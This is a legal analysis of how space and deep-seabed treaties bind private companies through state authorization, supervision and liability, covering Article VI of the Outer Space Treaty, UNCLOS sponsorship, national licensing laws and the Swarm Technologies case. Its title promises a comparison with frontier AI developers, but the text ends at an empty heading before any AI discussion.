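# State licensing and supervision of private companies in space and seabed law, and its fit for frontier AI developers

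## How treaties that bind only states reach private companies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars national claims to the Moon or any other part of space, and the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) bars them in "the Area", its term for the seabed and subsoil beyond national jurisdiction. Private companies operate satellites in space and explore the deep seabed for polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps of rock. Both treaties govern these companies through their home states. A state must authorize and supervise its companies' activities, and other states can hold it to account when something goes wrong.

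Treaties reach companies through states because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A company exists under the law of some country and takes its duties from that law. *Democracy's Final Frontier* (McDonald, 2025), a McGill University thesis on private actors in space law, gives the orthodox position that international law does not recognize private actors as its subjects, so a company has no direct duties under the Outer Space Treaty. There are limited exceptions. *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (Robison, 2020), a law review article, cites a United States statute that lets foreigners sue in American courts over wrongs that violate international law, but such suits are possible only because a national legislature allowed them.

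A state harmed by a foreign company therefore usually needs a claim against another state, which it can base on one of three grounds. The company's conduct may count as the other state's own. The other state may have broken its own duty by failing to control the company. Or it may have agreed in advance to pay for damage regardless of fault.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Lawyers call the first of these attribution, the rule that treats someone's conduct as the conduct of a state. The default rules come from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. Under its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The law does not attribute to a state everything its nationals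 and companies do, though the Commission notes in its commentary that this would be possible in theory. The Commission wanted to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organization, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

Private conduct is thus not the state's, with a few exceptions, three of which matter for companies. Under Article 5, a company's acts count as the state's when national law has given the company some governmental authority and the company is using it. The Commission's examples include a private security firm that guards prisoners and a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it polices the line but not when it sells tickets. According to the commentary, it is not enough that national law permits an activity as part of the general regulation of the community. Under the default rules, then, a launch licence or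 a mining permit does not make the holder's conduct the state's.

Article 8 covers companies that act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in the particular operation that did the harm. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels it financed in Nicaragua, but declined to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. Heavy funding and general dependence did not show that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. A later criminal tribunal, for the former Yugoslavia, preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the Commission says that tribunal was deciding a different question. State ownership of a company is not enough either. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, the claims tribunal refused to attribute the seizure to Iran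 without proof that the government had used its ownership to bring it about.

The last exception, Article 11, covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards. Robison gives the standard example, the student occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice attributed the occupation to Iran because its government had endorsed it and kept it going.

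These exceptions rarely cover an ordinary commercial operator. A satellite company that raises its own money, holds no public powers and takes no orders from a ministry falls outside all of them. But the Commission's rules give way where a state has made a specific undertaking or guarantee, so a treaty can attribute more private conduct to a state than the default rules do.

### The state's own duty to prevent harm

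A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent or punish a private act, even when the act itself is not attributed to the state. After gunmen killed the chairman and several members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil in 1923, a panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminals. Similarly, the International Law Commission says that when intruders take over an embassy, the host state is not responsible for their acts, but is responsible for failing to protect the building or regain control of it.

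The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, decided in 1949. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Strait, and forty-five officers and sailors died. Nobody ever proved who had laid the mines. According to the court's summary of the judgment, the judges did not seriously consider the idea that Albania had laid them alone, since its coast had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain's allegation that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albanian connivance failed for lack of evidence.

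The court still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. Laying the field took at least two hours, and the government was closely guarding those waters at the time, with coastguards watching from the heights. Albania therefore had a duty to warn shipping, and it had time to do so, because two hours passed between a lookout's report of the British ships and the first explosion. The court based this duty partly on the general principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights (reproduced in the IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 2016).

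The principle applies whether private wrongdoers or a foreign navy laid the mines. But the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. Britain had to prove that Albania knew about them, and the court let it do so by inference only because a state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from getting direct proof. Britain also had no right to enter Albanian waters and gather the proof itself. The court unanimously found that the Royal Navy violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the strait three weeks after the explosions, against Albania's express wishes.

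The other difficulty is that the duty, as the court framed it in 1949, concerns a state's own territory. A satellite in orbit and a nodule collector on the floor of the Pacific are outside any state's territory, so the duty does not obviously cover them. Later treaties extended states' duties to activities beyond their territory. UNCLOS, for example, requires states to ensure that activities under their "jurisdiction or control" do not cause pollution damage to other states.

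What a state must do to comply depends on the kind of obligation it has accepted. A state breaches an obligation of result whenever the required result does not occur, but it breaches an obligation of conduct only if its efforts are inadequate. For example, if a government promises that no rocket stage launched by its companies will land on a neighbour's territory, it breaches that promise when a stage lands there. If it promises only to take proper care to prevent this, the neighbour must also show a lack of care, such as officials approving the launch without checking the trajectory. Due diligence, a duty to make adequate efforts to prevent a harm or breach, is an obligation of conduct, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs.

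The clearest application of this to companies comes from seabed law. Article 139 of UNCLOS gives states the "responsibility to ensure" that private miners comply with its rules. In its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that "responsibility" here means an obligation, as the Spanish text (*estarán obligados*) makes plain. In general international law, the word means being answerable for a breach. The chamber held that states have an obligation of conduct. A state must "exercise best possible efforts", but it is not automatically liable when a company breaks the rules.

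The chamber's reasoning explains why treaty drafters like the word "ensure". Making a state liable for every violation by everyone under its jurisdiction seems unreasonable, and relying on the rule that private conduct is not the state's seems equally unsatisfactory. Due diligence is a middle course. It requires a state not only to legislate but also to enforce its rules with vigilance and monitor private operators, a requirement the chamber borrowed from a 2010 judgment about pulp mills on the Uruguay River. The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and measures that were once sufficient can become insufficient as scientific knowledge grows. The drawback of this flexibility is that the injured state has to prove what another government's regulators failed to do.

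### Paying whoever is at fault

A state can spare others that burden by agreeing to pay for damage even when it has broken no international rule. The International Law Commission notes that states sometimes owe compensation for conduct that international law allows, as when a government lawfully takes private property for a public purpose. The state would then act wrongfully only if it failed to pay.

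Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, in the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, makes a state liable for damage a space object causes to another state or its people if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. The article applies whether or not the state was careless, and even if the object belonged to a private firm. The Liability Convention of 1972 kept this strict rule for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight, but made liability for damage elsewhere, such as a collision in orbit, depend on fault.

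Under UNCLOS, by contrast, a state that sponsors a miner is not liable for damage from the miner's breach if it has adopted laws and taken administrative measures "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance". A government that regulates carefully therefore has a complete defence when its miner ruins a stretch of seabed, but must still pay when a company's rocket falls on a foreign town. The difference goes back to how each regime came to admit private companies.

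### The bargain over space

When diplomats drafted the space rules in the 1960s, the American and Soviet governments carried out nearly all space activity. Robison recounts that the United States foresaw private commerce in space, while the Soviet Union wanted national governments to control space activities. A 1962 Soviet draft would have reserved space for states. The compromise allowed private operators on condition that states took responsibility for them. It first appeared in a declaration of principles that the United Nations General Assembly adopted unanimously in December 1963, and then, with small changes, in Article VI of the 1967 treaty.

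Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether governmental agencies or non-governmental entities carry them on, and must assure that those activities conform to the treaty. The activities of non-governmental entities also "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define the appropriate state, and lawyers still dispute how far the opening words attribute private conduct to states. McDonald reads them as a special rule that makes private conduct in space the state's own, while Robison would tie responsibility to actual government control.

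Both powers got what they most wanted, and answering for private operators was a small burden in 1967 because there were so few of them. The treaty also left control entirely to governments, with no international body to grant permission or carry out inspections.

### Common heritage and the seabed

The seabed negotiations began with a different worry, that the few countries with the technology to mine the seabed would take the minerals for themselves. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1970. The conference that wrote UNCLOS split over who should do the mining. Many developing countries wanted an international body to do it, while industrial countries wanted access for their companies.

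UNCLOS created the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which acts on behalf of mankind as a whole and controls mineral activities in the Area. Under what ITLOS calls the "parallel system", the ISA may mine through its own organ, the Enterprise, while states, state enterprises and private companies may mine in association with the ISA. A company needs a contract with the ISA, and to apply for one it needs a sponsoring state, a party to UNCLOS that vouches for the company and must ensure that it complies. The company's state of nationality must sponsor it. If another state or that state's nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

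UNCLOS does not treat nationality or control as enough to guarantee a company's good behaviour on the seabed, so it also requires a government to sponsor the company. States can choose which companies to sponsor, if any, and for a long time it was unclear what obligations they took on by doing so. In space, by contrast, a state is responsible for its "national activities" even if it never agreed to a particular venture.

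The question arose because Nauru, a small Pacific state, sponsored an application by the company Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. in 2008. Sponsorship had been little tested until then. Even in 2011, all but one of the existing contractors had entered through a simplified procedure for "pioneer investors" who predated the regime. Nauru told the ISA in 2010 that a sponsor's potential liabilities could exceed everything it had, and asked for legal guidance. The ISA's Council, its executive organ, put three broader questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges within ITLOS, the court that UNCLOS created for disputes about the sea. The chamber hears cases about the Area and advises the ISA on request. It answered unanimously in February 2011. *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a note from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), reports that this was the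 first time anyone had called on the chamber. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but no other court has examined at comparable length what a government owes for a private company it sponsors.

The two regimes can be set side by side, part by part.

| Part | Space | Deep seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility rule | States answer for national activities, private ones included (Outer Space Treaty, Article VI) | Sponsoring states must ensure that companies comply (UNCLOS, Article 139) |
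| Prior permission | Authorization by the appropriate state | Sponsorship by a state, plus an ISA contract |
| Monitoring | Continuing supervision by the appropriate state | Control by the ISA, with the sponsoring state's help |
| Register | National registers of space objects; the state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control | No equivalent for equipment; ISA contracts fix who may explore |
| Technical standards | United Nations debris guidelines, voluntary in themselves | ISA regulations and contract terms; the rules for commercial mining are unfinished |
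| International regulator | None | The ISA, with the Seabed Disputes Chamber for disputes |

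## State responsibility for private space activities under Article VI

Lawyers disagree about most of the key terms in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Their main dispute is over whether a state is itself in breach when a company breaks the treaty's rules. On one reading it automatically is, and on the other it is in breach only if it failed to take adequate steps to prevent the company's breach.

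### What the article requires

The opening clause makes states responsible for national activities in space, including private ones. But as McDonald points out, a claimant must still show a breach of an international obligation, such as the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A satellite company that cheats its customers does not breach the treaty, even if it breaks national law.

The next clause makes states responsible for "assuring" that national activities conform to the treaty. Clauses of this common type normally create a duty of due diligence, as in seabed law. The second sentence requires states to authorize and supervise private activities, so a state has to give permission beforehand and keep monitoring for as long as the activity lasts. When states work through an international organization, both the organization and its members that are parties to the treaty are responsible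 for compliance, so governments cannot avoid the duty by operating satellites jointly through such a body.

Even the phrase "in outer space" is open to dispute. The jurist Bin Cheng, whose account of Article VI most space lawyers follow, set no fixed limits on it, and a broad reading could include ground-based radio astronomy. McDonald would limit the phrase to activities that take place in space or make space accessible and usable.

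### Two readings of "responsibility"

Suppose a company hides microbes aboard a Mars lander that its government has licensed, and contaminates the landing site in a way the treaty forbids. On Cheng's reading, the state has broken the treaty, however careful its officials were. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat who wrote a 2010 book on the question, would apply the ordinary rules of attribution. The contamination would be the state's act only if, for example, the government had directed it. Otherwise the state would be in breach only if its officials had failed in their own duties, say by never inspecting the lander.

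Article VI makes states responsible for national activities *and* for assuring that those activities conform to the treaty. Cheng argued that if the article required only due diligence, the second responsibility would have been enough, so the first must add something. He thought it adds direct responsibility for what private operators do. He also argued that if "national activities" meant only the state's own activities, including those it runs through private firms, the article would merely repeat the general law.

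The drafting history partly supports him, since the Soviet Union accepted private operators only on condition that states took responsibility for them. McDonald adds that the negotiators had a British proposal from December 1962, which gave states equal rights in space "for themselves and for their nationals" but did not make them responsible for what those nationals did. The United States proposed instead that a state should bear responsibility for any launch from its territory, or with its assistance or permission. The final text kept the American language on responsibility and extended it from launches to activities in general.

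Schmeichel follows the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words take their ordinary meaning in context and drafting history is supplementary. He reads "national activities" in Article VI as activities of the nation. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans "national appropriation", uses "national" for acts of states, while Article IX separately mentions activities planned by a state "or its nationals". So the drafters had a phrase for private persons and did not use it in the first sentence of Article VI. Schmeichel also doubts that they would have put such a large departure from general law into a treaty of basic principles. He found very little discussion of that sentence in the negotiating records.

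Stotler (2025), in *Interpretation as Creation*, concludes that both of these opposite readings can be correct, and that choosing between them takes more than strict legal method. Cheng's redundancy argument is weaker than it seems, because the treaty restates existing law elsewhere; for example, Article III requires states to follow international law in space. The International Court of Justice also expects a special rule of attribution to be "clearly expressed". McDonald thinks Article VI meets that standard, but a rule that depends so heavily on a conjunction is at best a borderline case.

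Schmeichel's reading is difficult to sustain because the phrase "national activities" appears twice in Article VI. If it means only the state's own activities, then the duty to assure conformity also covers only those, and only the sentence on authorization and supervision applies to ordinary companies. This makes it hard to explain why the drafters mentioned non-governmental entities in the first sentence, unless they meant only government contractors. Schmeichel also gave little weight to the earlier dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is the best evidence of the concessions the negotiators were exchanging.

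How much the two readings differ in practice depends partly on the duty to assure conformity. If that duty covers private companies and is an obligation of result, the state breaches it whenever a company breaks the treaty, and the two readings have nearly the same effect. If it is an obligation of conduct, the state can defend itself by showing that it took care.

McDonald tries to soften this choice by arguing that no state is responsible for what it could not have prevented. Her example is Swarm Technologies, an American company that launched four small satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator refused permission, fearing that the satellites would be too hard to track. McDonald thinks the United States had done everything possible and would not have been responsible if Swarm had gone on to breach the treaty. But this defence assumes the due-diligence reading.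 If Swarm's acts counted as acts of the United States itself, the regulator's efforts would not matter, except in the narrow cases where general law excuses a breach. The United States had also arguably not done everything possible, since Swarm could get round the refusal by going to India.

### What states have done

No international court has decided whether a private operator's breach of the Outer Space Treaty counts as a breach by the state. McDonald relies mainly on national space laws, from Sweden's of 1982 onwards, and argues that Article VI is now customary law and binds even states outside the treaty. Liechtenstein has had a space law in force since January 2024, though it has neither signed nor ratified the treaty. But a government would pass the same law if it owed only due diligence, so these laws are good evidence that states accept a duty to regulate private operators but weak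 evidence on whether the operators' breaches are attributable to the state.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 gives Cheng's view a little more support. It repeats the rule in Article VI and then refers to non-governmental entities under a state's "jurisdiction", which suggests that the rule was never limited to government activities. The General Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote, but few states, and none of the major space powers, have joined it.

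Governments invoke Article VI against each other. In December 2021 China notified the United Nations that satellites of the American company SpaceX had passed close enough to its space station to endanger the crew, and it reminded other states that they are responsible for private activities in space. The complaint does not show whether China held the United States responsible for SpaceX's conduct itself or for supervising the company badly.

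Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* argues that the two readings lead to similar outcomes, although the choice between them will shape how the law develops. That seems right for day-to-day regulation, because spaceflight is dangerous enough that due diligence already requires a lot. The claim is harder to sustain for armed conflict. McDonald begins with the Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian forces connected. If a company's conduct in space is its government's conduct for all purposes, the United States itself was providing that service.

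Customary law grows out of what states do. McDonald's larger worry is that if companies' acts count as state practice, companies will help make rules that do not directly bind them, even though they represent no electorate. Limiting Cheng's rule to responsibility for breaches, which is all the text mentions, would avoid both results.

### Which state is responsible

The treaty does not define "national activities". The simplest view is that they are the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Supporters of this view rely on the words "or its nationals" in Article IX, which Schmeichel uses to argue the opposite. They must also decide which state a company belongs to. The International Court of Justice normally looks to the place of incorporation and the registered office, but a company's headquarters, main business and shareholders can all be in other states.

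Some lawyers instead equate national activities with those for which the state is a launching State, meaning any state that Article VII makes liable for a space object. This would make the same government both responsible and liable. Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, objects that Article VI covers activities in space generally, not only launches. On the launching-State view, if a company buys a satellite already in orbit and its home state played no part in the launch, that state would have no responsibility for how the company uses the satellite.

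The view closest to national practice is that a state's national activities are those under its jurisdiction, because it makes sense to hold a state responsible for what it can legally control. Jurisdiction covers activities on the state's territory, its nationals abroad, and the space objects on its register. *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) uses a survey of more than two dozen national laws to narrow the range of acceptable meanings of the term.

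In her statement in Aoki, Jah and Hobe's *Authorization of Space Activities*, Setsuko Aoki reports that most states regulate both activities carried out from their territory and their nationals' activities elsewhere, while some regulate only one of the two. She adds that a state is responsible for its nationals' wrongful acts in space whatever its own space law contains. A government therefore cannot reduce its international responsibility for those acts by writing a narrow statute.

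The term "appropriate State" is also unclear. The 1963 declaration required authorization by "the State concerned", which fairly clearly meant a state that was responsible for the activity. The treaty changed this to "the appropriate State Party", in the singular, and left it unclear whether only one of several responsible states has the duty to authorize. McDonald presumes that the appropriate state is normally the state of nationality. Stephan Hobe, another of the three specialists, assigns the duty to the launching State. Other candidates are the state from whose territory the company mainly operates and the state most closely involved, though that last test only restates the question.

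Von der Dunk observes that every state that has legislated has treated itself as the "appropriate" state under Article VI. A company can therefore need licences from several governments for a single satellite. It can also end up with no licence if each government thinks another should issue it.

### Liability for damage

Under Article VI, a state is responsible for the space activity itself and can breach the article even if no damage occurs, for instance by letting a company operate entirely unsupervised. Liability under Article VII arises from the launch, so a launching State stays liable for the object even if someone else later owns or operates it.

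Where the Liability Convention requires fault, as for a collision in orbit, the victim must show that the damage was the fault of the launching State or of "persons for whom it is responsible". The unsettled questions about Article VI therefore arise here too. States that launch together are each liable for the whole amount. Governments present claims to each other through diplomatic channels, and if they cannot agree, either can ask for a claims commission. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

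The one well-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet reconnaissance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a large area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million of it. In 1981 it accepted C$3 million from the Soviet Union, which did not admit liability. Canada recovered only about half of its claim even though the case was about as simple as a claim can be, because the Soviet state ran the satellite and the debris fell on land, where Canada did not have to prove fault. The case did not test what happens when the operator is a private company.

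### One satellite and four states

Suppose a company is incorporated in state A and its shareholders live in state B. A private rocket firm launches the company's satellite from state C, and the company's staff control the satellite from state D.

| State | Link to the satellite | Responsible under Article VI? | Liable under Article VII? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Place of incorporation | Yes, if nationality or jurisdiction is the test | Disputed; only if a company's purchase of a launch counts as its state procuring it |
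| B | Home of the shareholders | Probably not, since ownership does not normally decide a company's nationality | Probably not |
| C | Launch site | For the launch; afterwards mainly if C registers the satellite | Yes, permanently |
| D | Control room | Yes, if jurisdiction over territory is the test | No |

In its fifth year, the satellite hits another country's satellite because the staff in D ignored a warning. A and D are the natural states to hold responsible, and each could claim to be the appropriate State or try to pass that role to the other. But D is not a launching State, and A may not be one. C certainly is, because, as von der Dunk puts it, "once a launching state, always a launching state". However, C did nothing wrong itself, and it is not clearly responsible for the careless staff. The victim could find that the state it can most easily call liable is not at fault, and that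 the states connected to the fault deny being launching States.

If the satellite falls on a town instead, C has to pay even without proof of fault, although it lost legal control over the operator once the satellite separated from the rocket. C can protect itself by requiring the rocket firm's launch contract to make the operator reimburse any claim. Von der Dunk thinks C would do better to insist on being the state that registers the satellite, because the state of registry keeps jurisdiction over an object in space.

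B is the least likely to face a claim, although some governments have worried about such remote links. Britain's licensing law covered procuring a launch in such broad terms that critics feared a bank would need a licence just to finance a satellite.

### Must a state regulate every private activity?

In the United States, the debate over Article VI has mostly been about activities that no agency licenses. Congress set up licensing for launches, re-entries, radio transmissions and imaging of the Earth, but not for newer ventures such as lunar habitats or asteroid mines. A White House report of April 2016 found that the existing rules did not by themselves give the government a clear way to fulfil its Article VI obligations for these newer ventures.

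The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, had already faced this problem. It reviews payloads before launch and can block one that would jeopardize a foreign policy interest. In 1999 it did not clear a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would have had authority over the tug in orbit. In 2016 it cleared a lunar lander built by Moon Express, reasoning that it could hold the company to the promises in its application. It warned that it might need more authority from Congress for future missions.

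In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018), Montgomery, an American space lawyer, argues on US constitutional grounds that the FAA cannot use Article VI to block private space activity. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty provisions are not enforceable federal law until Congress passes legislation to implement them. Montgomery places Article VI among these provisions because the words "shall require" call for later action, and because someone must still choose what to regulate and how. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, also told the Senate in 1967 that only the provisions he had identified would take effect without legislation, and Article VI was not among them.

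The FAA argues that Congress gave it the power to protect foreign policy interests. Montgomery replies that this power does not let an agency make new law, and that Congress had told the FAA not to regulate activities in orbit. Her reply does not fully answer the FAA's argument, because a statute that protects foreign policy can cover the country's interest in keeping its treaties, even if nobody could enforce the treaty itself in an American court.

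That argument leaves open whether the United States would be breaching its treaty obligations to other countries. In *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*, a post on her blog Ground Based Space Matters, Montgomery argues that it would not. Article VI does not state that *all* private activities need oversight, she reasons, so each country may decide which ones do. If Congress has not required a licence for playing the harp in space, an unlicensed harpist does not put the United States in breach. She regards a state's responsibility for its companies as the treaty's remedy for a failure to regulate, so a government that leaves an activity unregulated risks having to answer for it later.

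Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel and a member of the American delegation in the 1960s, took the opposite view, writing in 1967 that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space. An article in SpaceNews similarly argues that the United States has accepted a legal obligation by licensing private space activities for decades. Montgomery draws the opposite conclusion from the same practice, because Congress has chosen particular activities to license each time and left others, such as space tourism, without a licence of their own.

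The text of Article VI supports Montgomery's opponents. It refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exception, and a duty that each state could waive for any activity it chose would hardly be a duty. Montgomery is more persuasive when she points out that the treaty prescribes neither the form of authorization nor the frequency of supervision. A state could presumably permit harmless activities through a general rule and check on them rarely, which would address the example of the harpist without exempting asteroid miners.

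Moriba Jah, the third contributor to Aoki and colleagues' paper, takes the strictest view, that all private activity in space must be supervised at all times. He thinks every government fails this standard because, although states authorize satellites fairly well, none can monitor them continuously. The growing number of satellites, he argues, is making this harder. He recommends that governments refuse permission to any operator that does not supply the data they need to supervise it.

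## How national space licences are granted and supervised

Article VI lets states decide how to authorize and supervise private space activities. The closest thing to a common template is the UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration* (resolution 68/74, 2013), which suggests eight elements for a national space law: scope, jurisdiction, authorization, licence conditions, supervision, a register of space objects, liability and insurance, and transfers in orbit. The resolution is not binding, and the Assembly noted that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaties.

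Jah's complaint that states authorize satellites better than they monitor them fits national laws fairly well. Governments check a mission in some detail before launch. Their powers after launch vary more, and even the strongest are limited because inspectors cannot visit a satellite in orbit.

### Who must apply

The General Assembly recommends that a state license space activities carried out from its territory and activities its citizens and companies carry out elsewhere. If another state already has jurisdiction over an activity, the licensing state should consider not duplicating that state's requirements.

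In Britain, the Space Industry Act 2018 applies to activities carried out from the United Kingdom, and the Outer Space Act 1986 applies to British nationals and companies operating abroad. Under France's Space Operations Act of 2008, anyone launching from French territory needs permission, as do French operators who launch elsewhere or control a satellite in orbit. Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 requires anyone who controls a satellite from a facility in Japan to get a permit. A Japanese company with its control room abroad therefore doesn't need one, although Aoki thinks Japan would still be responsible for the company's wrongful acts in space.

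In the United States, different agencies license different space activities. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio transmissions, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) licenses imaging of the Earth. If an American company wants to launch a camera satellite from Florida, it needs approval from the FCC and NOAA, while the rocket company needs a licence from the FAA.

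India licenses private space missions without a full space statute. IN-SPACe, an authorization centre the government created in 2020, approves them under a 2023 national policy and detailed 2024 guidelines.

### Review and conditions

Under resolution 68/74, licence conditions should protect people, property and the environment and prevent harmful interference with other space activities. They can also reflect national security and foreign policy interests and address the applicant's experience and technical qualifications.

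The British Outer Space Act sets three tests for a licence. The activity must not endanger public health or safety, must be consistent with the country's international obligations, and must not impair national security. The Civil Aviation Authority has applied these tests since it took over licensing in 2021. In France, the minister responsible for space decides after the French space agency, CNES, checks the mission against detailed technical regulations. The state also checks the applicant's character, finances and professional competence.

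The American agencies divide the same questions among themselves. The FAA estimates the danger the rocket poses to the public and reviews the payload, the FCC examines radio interference, and NOAA considers whether the satellite's images could threaten national security. The FCC also reviews how the operator will limit debris. Regulators in most spacefaring countries now require operators to limit debris in some form.

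### Who pays for accidents

Governments are liable as launching States, which gives them a financial reason to license carefully. They also try to pass the cost of this liability on to operators. The General Assembly suggests that states seek recourse from operators and require insurance.

Britain requires licence holders to indemnify the government against claims, up to a limit set in the licence. French law lets the state recover what it has paid from the operator, but caps the amount at between €50 million and €70 million unless the operator caused the damage deliberately. A small company might be unable to find insurance without a cap, but a cap leaves taxpayers to pay the excess after the worst accidents.

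The United States requires insurance for launches and re-entries, in an amount based on the FAA's estimate of the largest loss that is reasonably likely, but has no general insurance requirement for satellites in orbit. Japan has similar rules. The distinction is partly justified, since a rocket can kill people on the ground. But the launching State can face a claim for a collision in orbit years after the launch insurance has expired.

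| State | Who needs permission | Cover for damage | Change of operator in orbit | Main powers after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the activity: launch, radio or imaging | Insurance for launches and re-entries | FCC approves the transfer of a radio licence | FCC and NOAA enforce licence conditions; the FAA has no general power in orbit |
| United Kingdom | Operators in the UK, and British nationals and companies abroad | Indemnity to the government up to a limit; insurance normally required | Regulator must consent | Inspect sites, demand data, order an operator in breach to stop or dispose of the satellite |
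| France | Anyone launching from France, and French operators elsewhere | Insurance or another guarantee; the state bears most losses above a cap | Prior authorization | Inspect sites and order safety measures at any time |
| Luxembourg | Operators in Luxembourg, and its nationals and companies abroad | Operator must show that it can cover its risks | Minister must approve | Minister supervises and can withdraw permission |
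| Japan | Those launching from Japan or controlling satellites from there | Insurance or other security for launches | Approval for a transfer within Japan; notice for a transfer abroad | Demand reports, inspect offices, order corrections |
| India | Private operators under national guidelines | Terms of each authorization | Approval by IN-SPACe | Terms of each authorization, without a space statute behind them |

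### Supervision after launch

The General Assembly recommends "continuing supervision and monitoring", but a government can follow this recommendation without sending inspectors, because the Assembly's examples are "a system of on-site inspections or a more general reporting requirement".

France has the broadest powers of the six states. Its officials can inspect an operator's premises, and the authorities can at any time order whatever measures they consider necessary for safety, public health or the environment. They must consult the operator first unless the danger is immediate. They could, for example, order an operator to move a satellite out of another's way even if the operator had complied with every condition of its licence.

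The British power to give orders under the 1986 Act is narrower, because it applies only when an operator has no licence or breaks its conditions. The government can then order the operator to stop the activity or dispose of the satellite, and can get a court warrant to take action itself. The licence can add other controls, such as inspections of equipment and a duty to get approval before changing orbit. Japanese officials can enter an operator's offices, demand reports and order it to correct violations.

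US supervision is strongest at launch. The FAA can place observers at launch sites and halt a dangerous launch immediately, but it has no general authority over satellites between launch and re-entry. NOAA can order some licensees to restrict their imaging temporarily for national security reasons. The FCC sets conditions and can impose penalties, but it depends heavily on information from operators. Since 2022, for example, it has required SpaceX to report twice a year on failed Starlink satellites and on manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The US government warns operators of possible collisions but normally lets them decide whether to move their satellites.

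Legal powers are less effective over a satellite in orbit than over a factory. Inspectors can check the control room and its records, but not the satellite itself. An order to manoeuvre is useless if the satellite has no propulsion or has stopped responding. Withdrawing the licence can stop a mission before launch, but after launch it leaves the satellite in orbit and removes permission to control it from the company that knows how. A regulator would usually do better to keep the operator in charge and punish it in other ways. French law, for example, provides for a €200,000 fine for operating without authorization, and French criminal law multiplies maximum fines by five for companies.

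Selling a satellite makes supervision harder because the buyer may be in another country. Resolution 68/74 recommends that States continue supervision after a transfer, either by requiring authorization for it or by making the parties report the change. A launching State has good reason to require authorization, because the sale may be its last chance to make the new operator promise to reimburse it for any claims.

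### Swarm Technologies

The best-known enforcement case is Swarm Technologies' launch from India. Swarm, a Californian startup, planned a constellation of 100 tiny satellites to connect devices to the internet. The first four, called SpaceBEEs, were each a quarter of the size of a standard single-unit cubesat, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* on Space.com. In December 2017, the FCC refused Swarm's request for experimental permission to communicate with the satellites because it was concerned about tracking them.

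Swarm launched them anyway on 12 January 2018. ARRL, the American amateur radio association, reports that the company then exchanged signals between the satellites and ground stations in the US state of Georgia for more than a week. The FCC opened an investigation in March, after reports of the launch surfaced. It found that before the launch, Swarm had also run unauthorized tests of a link between a weather balloon and a ground station, and of other equipment. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company in history to launch satellites without authorization from any government regulator.

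The FCC (2018) settled the case in an order released on 20 December. Swarm agreed to pay a $900,000 civil penalty, follow a five-year compliance plan and file pre-launch reports for the next three years. By then it had redesigned its satellites. GeekWire reports that three of the new ones reached orbit that month on a SpaceX rocket, with the FCC's approval. The FCC also issued a notice reminding the industry that satellite licences are compulsory.

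The FCC refused Swarm permission because the four satellites posed a danger to other satellites, but it had authority over them only because they carried radio transmitters. Without radios, they would not have needed an FCC licence. The FCC had no control over the Indian rocket, and the FAA's payload review did not apply because it covers only launches that the FAA licenses.

The case also gives mixed evidence on deterrence. Swarm paid a settlement that was large for a startup, but it had approved satellites in orbit eleven months after the illegal launch. The FCC's strongest leverage was probably that Swarm needed its permission to build the constellation and serve American customers. A company with no plans to do business in the United States would have had much less reason to settle. India became a launching State for four satellites that another government had judged too risky.

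### The American gap

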